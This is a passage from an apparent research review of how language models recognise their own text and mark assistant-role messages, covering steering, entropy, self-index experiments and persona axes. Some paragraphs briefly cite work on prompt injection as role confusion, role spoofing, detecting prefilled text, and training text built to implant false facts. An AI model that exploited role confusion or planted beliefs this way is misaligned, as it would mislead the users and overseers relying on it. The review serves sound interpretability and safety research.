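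The texts about motorcycles and donated socks are close in style. They share a friendly, encouraging tone, but not a topic or a pattern of events. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches the model to produce texts like the high-scoring ones and avoid texts like the low-scoring ones.

One of the five lowest-scoring texts was an encyclopaedic passage about the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when it relates to themselves. This is only one passage, and it concerns people rather than chatbots, but it suggests that writing about the self is not enough to activate the vector. The scores might depend on tone instead of topic, with a chatbot's self-description scoring high because it is friendly and the clerk's story scoring low because it is bleak.

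### Is it a vector for "self"?

Ackerman and Panickssery argue that the vector is related to a concept of "self" in the model. They used a tool that shows which words a hidden state makes more likely. The positive direction gave words such as "my" and "I", and the negative direction "their" and "other". Steering also changed answers to questions unrelated to authorship. When the researchers asked who Optimus Prime is, describing him as a robot developed by Tesla, the steered model chose "I am" over "Someone else is".

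That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because "I am" was option A and the steered model may have favoured that letter. In another test, it chose option A even when this meant giving V as the Roman numeral for one. But it also chose "The author is myself" when that was option B, so a preference for A can't explain all its answers.

The vector may also represent something like approval. At very high strengths, steering made the model repeat "I am good", and the researchers note that "good" seems to be part of what the vector represents. This would fit the cheerful texts. The model may also associate itself with good writing.

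The correlations also limit what we can conclude. The researchers averaged each text's projection onto the vector over all layers and tokens, and compared it with the probability the model assigned to having written the text. The correlations were about 0.11 to 0.14 in magnitude, so the projection explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in that probability. At the position where the model gives its answer, the correlation was high from about layer 16 onwards, but this may be because the hidden state already contains the answer by then.

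The evidence better fits a modest reading, in which the model has a direction that helps produce the answer "I wrote this", and a text's tone shifts the model's representation slightly along that direction. It is much less clear whether this direction is a concept of self.

### Entropy on the model's own text

Perplexity depends on the tokens that actually appear in a text. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it:

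H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, H is log 2, or about 0.69 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five chat models the same 20 prompts and had every model read all the answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The prompts were identical, so differences in topic cannot easily explain this. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The base version of the main model did not show the effect, which again suggests that it comes from post-training.

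G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. The model's predictions differ when it reads its own text, but that does not show that it represents the text as its own. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. A model tends to become less uncertain about the next token after reading one that was less surprising than it expected. Its own text contains many such tokens, so its uncertainty could keep falling without any judgement about authorship.

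They also tested explicit recognition by asking the model, after it had answered a question, whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. The model appeared to judge this by comparing the answer with a topic it had settled on while reading the question. When the researchers replaced the stored information about the question with information that matched the supplied beginning, the model mostly stopped detecting that the beginning had been supplied. The part of this change that lay along directions for entropy and surprise had no effect on what the model reported.

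G. and Lindsey suggest that these separate mechanisms may explain why perplexity matters in some studies and not in others. But a model can only compare a text with its plan if it made the plan in the same conversation. If someone pastes in a story, the model would have to recognise it in some other way.

### Same articles, different manner

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) also tested whether the larger model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could tell its own summaries from human ones. The model was right 90% of the time on 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people. It gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones.

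G. then had the model summarise 30 news articles while playing various characters, and asked it, as the ordinary assistant, whether it had written the summaries. The probability of "Me" was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. The same model wrote both sets from the same articles, so the difference must come from how each character wrote. The model recognises a style close to its default persona's, and denies writing much of what it produces in other voices. If it had written the clerk's story in the voice of a crime novelist, it might well deny writing that too.

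Entropy predicted these answers fairly well. For each of 22 characters, G. measured how much higher the model's entropy on a summary was when it was the assistant than when it played that character. The larger this gap, the less often the assistant claimed to have written the summary (r = −0.81). But entropy can't be the whole explanation, because the model also correctly denies having written famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it reads with very low entropy because it has memorised them.

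G. tested whether entropy affects the answers by steering the model along a direction that tracks uncertainty about the next token. The effect depended on which tokens G. steered.

| Tokens steered | Direction | "Me" for own summaries | "Me" for human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| All | Towards low entropy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All | Towards high entropy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only those before the summary | Towards low entropy | About the same | 0.71 |
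| Only the summary | Either | 0.06 | Low |

Steering only the system prompt and instructions before a human-written summary made the model claim the summary as its own, but steering the summary itself never did. G. found that about 90% of the effect came from a component that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding text. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its state when it starts reading, which we would miss if we examined only the hidden states of the summary. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used 40 summaries and one model, but the difference between the two conditions is large.

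### What a classifier can find

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, looked for signs of authorship in hidden states without asking the model anything. They used 8,192 BBC news articles, each with one summary written by a person and one by the model. They averaged each summary's hidden states at one layer and trained a linear classifier to separate the human summaries from the model's.

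Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen summary by the model ranks above a randomly chosen one by a person, so 50% is chance. For four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier scored 98.6% to almost 100% without access to the articles. Perplexity scored 97% or more when the model was given the article and instructions, but only 32% to 52% without them.

The classifier hardly depended on topic. When the researchers trained it on technology news and tested it on entertainment news, it still scored 99.5%. Converting the summaries to lower case, removing punctuation and matching their lengths changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So even very short summaries contain strong evidence of authorship that doesn't depend on their subject.

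Without context, Llama3-8b-Instruct was right about only 40.6% of pairs from XSUM, which also consists of short BBC summaries. The classifier scored 99.2% on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different measures, and the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples. Still, the gap suggests that a model's hidden states can contain clear evidence of authorship that the model does not use in its answers.

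Ardoin and colleagues call this self-recognition, but the classifier mostly detects writing by language models in general. Trained on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, it was 98.0% accurate on that model's texts and 98.7% on those of Ministral-3-8B, a model from another company. Its training only required distinguishing a model's writing from people's, which didn't require learning what sets one model apart from another.

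### A mark that researchers plant

Ardoin and colleagues also report accuracies above 98% for identifying which of two copies of a model wrote a text. This was a different experiment, in which they first gave each copy an artificial signature. While one copy wrote, they added a random vector with 99.7% of its coordinates set to zero to the hidden states at a middle layer. They used a different random vector for the other copy.

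An unmodified copy of the model then read the texts, and a small neural network used the copy's hidden states to predict which vector had been active. The network classified each token, and each text received the majority label. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 99.1% on both news articles and answers to questions. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, it scored about 84% on news articles and 85% on answers.

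Even without a trained network, the researchers could identify the right vector 84.6% of the time by using cosine similarity to compare vectors with the hidden states. Their accuracy was still 77.8% after another program had thoroughly paraphrased the text. The planted vector changes which words the model chooses, and those words apparently move the hidden states of a model that later reads them in a similar direction. The trained network performed close to chance when a model from a different family wrote the texts.

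The experiment shows that two texts on unrelated subjects can also be close because both point slightly towards the same random vector. The researchers saw no obvious sign of this in the wording. But an ordinary model has no such vector added to it, so the 99% figure does not measure whether models recognise their own writing unaided.

### Why tests of frontier models disagree

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts and then judged all of them. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72.3% for texts of about 500, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no.

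This test partly measures how readily a model answers yes. GPT-5 almost never claimed to have written a text, and in one explanation it reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. A model could rank texts quite well by how likely it was to have written them and still answer no for every one. Ackerman and Panickssery's comparison of "Yes" probabilities would detect that ability, which a count of yes and no answers would miss.

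The models also did badly at choosing the author from a list of ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written 40% of the texts. Their explanations often associated good writing with these families.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models in several formats to find out why earlier studies had disagreed. Models generally did better comparing two texts than judging one. They also did better when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier turns. The self-index, which marks messages in a model's own turn, evidently cannot replace recognising who wrote them.

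Perceived quality heavily influenced the answers. Models recognised their own texts almost perfectly when the alternative came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. In the paired format, how often a model claimed its own texts correlated strongly with how often it rated them as better (R² of 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the type of task). Davidson and colleagues had found the same effect in 2024. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models in their study picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it.

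Differences in text quality may not fully explain how well models recognise their own writing. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from a public leaderboard to estimate how each model would do against an equally strong one. In the paired format with texts in the user's message, they estimated that 21 of 23 model configurations would score above chance, 17 of them clearly. But a leaderboard rating is an average over many tasks, so a model might still have preferred its own text in these particular pairs.

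### Knowing who wrote it without asking "did I?"

Newer models are much better at naming a text's author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models which company's system had written a story, news article or opinion piece, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models Bai and colleagues tested a year earlier were close to chance at a similar task.

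Accuracy was at most 35% for texts from eight other companies. The models usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest that some companies may have trained their models on other models' output. A text that Claude did not write can therefore be very close to Claude's writing.

A model can name the author of a text without recognising itself. Opus 5.5 can identify a text by Claude in the same way as a text by GPT, from what it has learned about how each writes. If it has also learned that it is Claude, it can infer that the text may be its own without remembering having written it.

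Most of this evidence concerns style, but Desai and colleagues also separated a text's wording from its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. Some of their test stories were devised by a model but written by people in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these cases, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. All three almost never attributed the ideas to AI when a person had supplied both the ideas and the wording.

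Some models can therefore recognise AI authorship from a story's plot, even after a person has rewritten the story. If a model had invented the clerk and his binder, Fable 5.2 might detect this in a person's retelling. It would be recognising the kind of plot that models tend to invent, which may be unrelated to how a model describes itself.

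## Does a model mark which messages in a conversation are its own?

In some models, the assistant's label is enough to change the hidden states of a cookbook recipe placed under it, even if nothing in the recipe's style suggests that the model wrote it.

### How a conversation becomes one text

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. A set of formatting rules called the *chat template* joins the messages. It typically puts a marker at the start and end of each message and a word for the sender's role after the opening marker. The main roles are *assistant* for the model, *user* for the person talking to it, and *system* for the developer's instructions.

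*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the template can insert the real markers. If a user types the same characters, the model receives ordinary tokens. A model could therefore always identify a message's sender by finding the most recent real marker and reading the role word after it. Two transformer layers are enough for this, but training doesn't guarantee that a model learns to do it.

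Li and colleagues distinguish the self-index, which marks a message as belonging to the model's own role, from self-reference, the ability to use that mark to recognise the message. They take the distinction from biology. A singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, but most animals that process their own signals differently from others' signals still fail to recognise themselves in a mirror.

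### The same text under three labels

The researchers used 150 short, neutral descriptions without role names or instructions, including one that begins "Ledger page Qingwu 1 lists three entries." The descriptions had only 30 different wordings, each in five versions with different numbers. The researchers fit directions on half of the wordings and kept the other half for testing.

The researchers placed each text in an Assistant message, a User message and a System message in turn. In the main experiment, this message opened the conversation, and a user's question or request followed. Real conversations rarely open with the assistant, so the researchers also tested an order in which the user first asked for a short description. The role label comes before the text, so attention can carry information about the label into the hidden states of the text's tokens.

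If the three versions of a text have different hidden states, the Assistant version isn't necessarily special, because any change to the input changes the hidden states. The researchers therefore compared the distances between the versions. If D_US is the Euclidean distance between the User and System versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the Assistant version to each of them, the *distance ratio* for the assistant is

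R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

Suppose the User and System versions are 2 apart and the Assistant version is 10 from each. Then R_A is 2/10, or 0.2. The corresponding ratio for the user, R_U, is the Assistant–System distance divided by the average distance from the User version to the other two, which gives 10/6, or about 1.67. The ratio for the system is the same. The role farthest from the other two has the smallest ratio. If all three distances were equal, every ratio would be 1. The component that all the hidden states share cancels out of these distances.

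A layer carries the self-index if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the 75 test texts. The researchers checked this both for the average hidden state over the text and at the last token before the model's answer. A model counts as having a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network meets the criterion.

By this rule, 13 of the 25 open-weight models had a self-index. That count alone is weak evidence that the assistant role is special, because the assistant would stand apart in about eight models if one role, chosen at random, stood apart in each. Some individual models gave much clearer results. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, the Assistant version stood apart at all 64 layers for every test text, including when the researchers used cosine distance or removed the dimensions with the highest variance.

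### A mark that some models don't use

To test recognition, the researchers asked each model whether the message before the question had been written by "you" (the AI assistant), the user or the system. A model passed if it chose "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for Assistant messages than for either of the other kinds.

| | Recognises its messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has a self-index | 7 | 6 |
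| Has no self-index | 0 | 12 |

If seven models were chosen at random from the 25, the probability that all seven would be among the 13 with a self-index is 0.004 (1,716 of 480,700 possible choices). This calculation treats the models as independent, but four of the seven belong to two families, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from seven unrelated models. With a looser threshold of 70% for the self-index, 16 models have one and the probability rises to 0.024.

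Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. When it could reason before answering, it attributed 96% of its own messages to itself and none of the others. Some other passes were marginal; for example, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B attributed only 17% of its own messages to itself, compared with 5% of System messages.

GLM-4.6V-Flash shows that a model can have a self-index without recognizing its own messages. The Assistant version was distinct from the others at all 40 of the model's layers, but when the model answered without reasoning, it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for its own messages and 0.54 for messages from another role. Reasoning also didn't compensate for a missing self-index, since the eight models that could reason but lacked one identified at most 8% of their own messages as theirs.

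Recognition and the self-index had almost no relation to scores on a graduate-level science benchmark and only a modest one to model size.

### Does the mark affect what the model predicts?

A difference between hidden states may have no effect on the model's output. Li and colleagues therefore compared a model's next-token predictions for the same text under different labels. They measured the difference with *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike.

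For a small difference δ between two hidden states in the last layer, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Divergence therefore grows with the square of the distance, unless the predictions are unusually sensitive or insensitive to the direction of the mark. In the example with distances of 10 and 2, changing the label from User to Assistant should alter the predictions about 25 times as much as changing it from User to System. In general, the ratio should be about 1/R_A².

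The 25 models followed this relationship fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In the seven models that recognised their own messages, the Assistant label had a median of 5.1 times the effect of switching between User and System. The median was 1.3 times in the models with only a self-index and 0.46 times in those with neither.

The mark also persisted through the text. In Qwen3.8-27B, 99% of the difference due to the Assistant label remained in the last third of the text, compared with 50% of the difference between User and System. When the researchers instead changed one ordinary word in an introductory sentence, such as "hospital" to "school", 39% of the resulting difference remained. A model could therefore represent a long story as its own well past the opening marker, but the texts tested had no more than 65 tokens.

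### Removing and installing the mark

The results so far are correlations. To test whether models use the mark when they answer, Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions that best accounted for the differences between the Assistant and User versions of the texts used for fitting. They then replaced a hidden state's components along those directions with the components from the same text under the other label.

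Suppose there are two dimensions, with one direction along the first axis, and the Assistant version is (5, 3) while the User version is (1, 4). Replacing the Assistant version's first component with the User version's gives (1, 3), which matches the User version along that direction and is otherwise unchanged. The researchers call this edit *removal* when it gives an Assistant message the User components, and *installation* when it gives a User message the Assistant components. They edited every layer, from the start of the text to the end of the question, but did not edit the label itself.

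They ran the edits on six models, one of them both with and without reasoning, which made seven configurations. The table shows how often each configuration answered "you" before editing, and how much of the gap between Assistant and User messages each edit closed. A value above 100% means the edit went past the other label's rate. The last column shows the effect of removal along eight random directions instead of the fitted ones.

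| Configuration | "You" for Assistant message | "You" for User message | Removal | Installation | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
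| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removing the directions almost eliminated the claim of authorship in every model. Installing them worked less consistently, and barely worked in GLM-5.3-Flash, where even 64 directions per layer closed only 21% of the gap. In MiMo and EXAONE, which barely recognised their own messages before the intervention, random directions also closed a noticeable part of the gap, so the effect is less specific in those two models.

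When the researchers asked for the last number in the message or the product of two unrelated numbers, every configuration was at least 93% correct with and without the edits, so the edits didn't simply damage the models. In the Qwen and gpt-oss configurations, exchanging the User and System components raised the rate of "you" answers by no more than 10 percentage points. The "you" answers therefore depended specifically on the Assistant components, and general confusion about roles wouldn't explain them.

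### A game that never asks who wrote what

Li and colleagues used a number-guessing game to test whether the edits affect only the answer to a direct question about authorship. Under the rules in the system message, one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. In a later message, one player announces that they are the setter. If that message has the Assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it has the User label, the model should guess a number.

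Before running the edits, the researchers required each model to play correctly in a short trial and to answer a control question. MiMo and EXAONE failed because they acted as the setter in nearly every game, regardless of who had made the announcement. The other models played under two versions of the rules that differed by one sentence, but gpt-oss-120b qualified only under the second. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model acted as the setter. Removal should make a model act as the setter less often after Assistant announcements, and installation should make it do so more often after User announcements.

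| Configuration | Removal, first rules | Removal, second rules | Installation, first rules | Installation, second rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | +5 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 | −36 | +56 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | −100 | – | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 | 0 | +52 | +66 |

None of the 18 edits had the opposite of the expected effect, and random directions changed the result by at most two points, so the mark affects more than one kind of answer. But five edits had no effect. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B stopped claiming the message when the mark was removed but still played as the message's author, so it must have had another way to work out its role. It could have used the label, which the edits left in place, or the rest of the conversation.

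### The mark may partly be formatting

Changing the label can change more than one word. Many recent models reason between special tags before they answer. When the template adds an earlier answer to the conversation, it may put an empty pair of these tags before the answer. User and System messages don't get these tags, so the tags alone could distinguish the Assistant version.

It largely did in Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers used a template option to leave out the block, the probability of "you" for the model's own messages without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The Assistant version was distinct at only nine of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network, so the model would no longer have counted as having a self-index in this mode.

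Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues infer that architecture alone doesn't produce the mark, and conjecture that it comes from training models to act as agents, which must keep their own records apart from everything else. But the templates of the two older models don't add an empty block, as Qwen3.8-27B's does, so the difference could come from the templates as much as from the training.

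The same problem affects the comparison between models. In the main experiment, all seven models that recognised their messages had templates that put extra formatting before an earlier Assistant message. At least seven of the 12 models with no self-index had templates that added none. In this sample, extra formatting therefore predicts recognition about as well as the self-index does.

Li and colleagues give evidence that the formatting added by chat templates does not fully explain the effect. When Qwen3.8-27B could reason before answering, it still claimed 63% of its messages as its own without the block, and the self-index was still present in most layers. In the two gpt-oss models, the researchers prevented later tokens from attending to the added formatting. The smaller model's rate of "you" fell from 0.77 to 0.61 and the larger one's from 0.97 to 0.94, so formatting explains little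 of the effect there. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index even though their templates add no formatting, but neither model recognises its own messages.

The researchers also point out that installation makes a model claim a User message as its own, even though that message has no added formatting. This is less convincing because the installed components came from the Assistant version, which did have that formatting, so they could just be a trace of the empty block.

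The natural order, in which the user asks for a description first, gives better evidence. In that order, Gemma-4-31B had a self-index and recognised its own messages, even though its template adds no formatting. A model can therefore recognise its own messages from the role word and the order of the conversation. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, the empty block still accounts for most of the effect.

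This affects how well the study explains the mark's origin. It has less bearing on whether a text's subject or plot could produce the mark, because the template adds the role word and the empty block whatever the message contains.

### Which texts get the mark

The mark depends on the source that the template assigns to a message. The cookbook recipe would get the mark if it appeared under the assistant's label, and a recipe the model wrote would lose it if a user pasted it into a new conversation. When a model in the experiment answered "you" for an Assistant message, it identified the label correctly, but not necessarily the author.

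Other studies also support distinguishing a message's label from who wrote it. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy on its own writing whatever the label, and that the Assistant label lowered it further. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frontier models can sometimes detect text they didn't write in their own turn, partly because the style doesn't match.

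The experiment by Li and colleagues compares each text with itself, so content plays no part in the mark. In ordinary conversations, content and labels are correlated because users tend to ask questions and assistants tend to explain things, so a model may use one as a substitute for the other. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical texts under different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. In the four open models they tested, the probes also responded to style, and they often classified text that sounded like one role as that role even when it had another label.

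When Edelman and colleagues asked models about the source of a message, some relied more on its content and others more on the formatting around it. According to *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), models fine-tuned to distinguish system from user text often used the type of task, or how near the text was to the beginning of the input, as a substitute for the label.

So a model might mark a stranger's text as the assistant's if it were written in an assistant's style. The probes in that study responded to writing style, and nobody has shown that a shared plot has the same effect. If a user sends the night clerk's story in the voice of a crime novelist, there is no known reason why the clerk's forgetting and his binder would lead the model to mark the story as its own.

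The label can still bring unrelated texts closer together. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift from the average of the User and System versions to the Assistant version pointed in a similar direction for different texts. At every layer, the cosine between a new text's shift and the average shift averaged above 0.76. If the recipe and the chatbot's self-description both appear in Assistant messages, their hidden states therefore share a component that they would lack in User messages. The clerk's story and a story about a hotel breakfast would gain the same component under the Assistant label.

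## Which characters and texts lie near the model's default persona?

A chat model can answer a question as a pirate, a librarian or a night clerk, and its hidden states differ between characters. The characters whose hidden states are closest to those of the ordinary assistant are mostly humans, such as interpreters, teachers and reviewers. Their jobs have nothing to do with AI, so a shared topic does not explain why they are close.

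### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues used a language model to list 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with five instructions for playing each. Three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the character views people who take credit for others' work. The models also gave 1,200 answers as themselves.

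Another language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character (with the model still calling itself an AI) or not in character. If a role had at least ten fully or partly in-character answers, the researchers averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all the tokens in those answers. Some roles had separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

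The researchers subtracted the average role vector from each role's vector and applied *principal component analysis*. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. A small number of these directions, or components, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles: four in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

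Every role answered the same questions, so the topic is roughly constant and the role vectors mostly reflect how each character answers. But a pirate who gives advice on friendship may well mention his crew and his ship, so a role vector can still partly reflect the character's favourite subjects.

### Interpreters are near and zealots are far

The first component runs from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. If the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant is only 0.03 from one end. On each of the next nine components it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so it is extreme only on the first. The roles' alignments with the first component correlate above 0.92 between every pair of the three models, so the models order the roles in much the same way.

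The table shows the roles with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to the default assistant.

| Model | Closest roles | Most distant roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch |
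| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

The close roles seem to behave similarly. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, the first component ran from calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Moral character seems to matter less, since the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant.

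The closest roles may be weaker evidence than they look. The judge could count an answer as fully in character if it didn't mention being an AI, and ordinary advice about friendship seldom does. "Generalist" may be close because the instruction barely changes how the model answers. The same could be true of "interpreter", since few of the questions call for interpreting. The map shows which instructions move a model away from its usual manner, but a real interpreter's writing might not be close to the assistant's.

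### How much of a hidden state is persona?

Lu and colleagues also examined hidden states across 18,777 assistant answers to prompts from a public collection of chats. The persona components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in these states, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

These percentages give a rough idea of how close a shared persona can bring two texts. Suppose a fraction p of the squared length of each centred vector lies in the persona components. If two texts match exactly in those components and are perpendicular in all others, their cosine is p. A perfect match in persona would give a cosine of only 0.19 to 0.34, which a difference in topic could easily hide. The fraction might be larger in a collection that included stories and role-play, because ordinary assistant answers all come from much the same persona.

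If the night clerk narrated his story in the assistant's calm, methodical voice, comparing whole vectors might therefore miss the resemblance. Projecting both texts onto the persona components would make it easier to detect. But the resemblance would be in manner, and would not depend on the clerk's forgetting or his binder.

### The map before post-training

Post-training doesn't seem to create this arrangement. Lu and colleagues took answers written by the chat version of Gemma, ran them through the base model and repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99 across the two models, although the component that all hidden states share could account for much of that.

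Lu and colleagues then tested what the Assistant Axis represents in base models. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steered the base models towards its assistant end. The steered models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious or spiritual purpose. They completed "I would describe myself as" more often with traits such as friendly and kind. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

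Directions for single traits also seem to form during pre-training. Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding such directions, called *persona vectors*, in 2025. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then apply difference-in-means. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted these vectors from successive versions of the Olmo base model and added them to its instruction-tuned version. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens of training had no reliable effect, but those from about 3 trillion tokens onwards clearly strengthened the trait.

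### The assistant in other languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. In Qwen3-32B, the cosine similarity between the English axis and the other languages' axes averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

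The English and Swahili axes have a cosine of only 0.378, and measurement noise explains little of the difference between them. Two independent runs in English gave axes with a cosine of 0.969, and two runs in Swahili gave 0.886. If the true axes were identical and the errors independent, the cosine between an English run and a Swahili run should be about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93.

The axis was generally closer to the English one in languages with more text on the web. The average cosine was 0.85 for the most common languages, 0.78 for the middle group and 0.58 for the least common. The model was also fully in character less often in less common languages, in 82% of answers in the first group and 38% in the last. Yoo and colleagues report that the trend remained when they used all the answers, including those not fully in character. A language model translated the instructions and questions,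 and no person checked them, so poor translations may still explain part of the trend.

Although Chinese is common on the web, its axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English axis and also differed from most of the others. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include a rule-following component, related to how Qwen3 models handle politically sensitive topics in Chinese.

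Language also affects the assistant's own position. Its answers in each of the other 30 languages were, on average, further from the assistant end of the English axis than its answers in English. A text's position therefore depends on its language as well as the character it expresses. Translating the clerk's story into Swahili might move it along the English axis even if the plot and the narrator's manner stayed the same.

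### Texts the model only reads

The role vectors come from answers that a chat model wrote in character, so they don't show where another author's pirate story would lie. The test with Gemma's base model partly addresses this, because the base model read answers it hadn't written and still arranged the roles in nearly the same way. But Gemma's chat model wrote those answers, and if the role instructions still preceded them, the base model could also have relied on the instructions.

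What a model reads affects the persona of its next answer. Lu and colleagues ran 15,000 user messages through a separate embedding model and used the embeddings to predict where the chat model's next answer would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice and questions about the model's inner processing all moved it away from its default persona. Persona and topic are therefore correlated in ordinary conversations. The role experiment used shared questions to prevent this correlation. These results cover only the model's answers, so they don't show where the hidden states of the messages themselves lie.

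One way to place a text on the axis is to have a fixed model read it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) did this with advice written by several fine-tuned models. Let a(M, T) be the average position when model M reads the texts T. The difference between the original model reading its own answers and a fine-tuned model reading its own is

a(M₁, T₁) − a(M₀, T₀) = [a(M₀, T₁) − a(M₀, T₀)] + [a(M₁, T₁) − a(M₀, T₁)]

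The first bracket measures how much the texts changed, and the second measures how much the model reading them changed. For one fine-tuned model, the shift was only about 0.06 standard deviations when the fixed model read the texts, but 0.63 when the fine-tuned model read them. For another group of models, the shift was about half a standard deviation even when the fixed model read the texts. A text's distance from "the assistant" therefore depends partly on which model reads it.

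Developers can also use persona vectors to screen training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a score for how far a training example's hidden states diverge from the base model's along a persona vector. A high score can be a sign that the example may change the model's character, sometimes in cases that an ordinary content filter misses.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to two kinds of training text used to implant false facts. For all seven facts, one kind scored 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations higher on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Differences on several other traits were close to zero, and for some facts the other kind scored higher on evil and callousness. The researchers would not expect the same signal from text written differently, which suggests that the scores depend partly on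 wording.

Persona vectors can only detect traits chosen in advance. They also overlap, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out, so a high score on one trait may partly reflect another. They might show that the clerk comes across as apathetic or eager to please. To detect his dependence on the binder, researchers would need a direction for that relation, which isn't a character trait.

### Features shared with fictional characters

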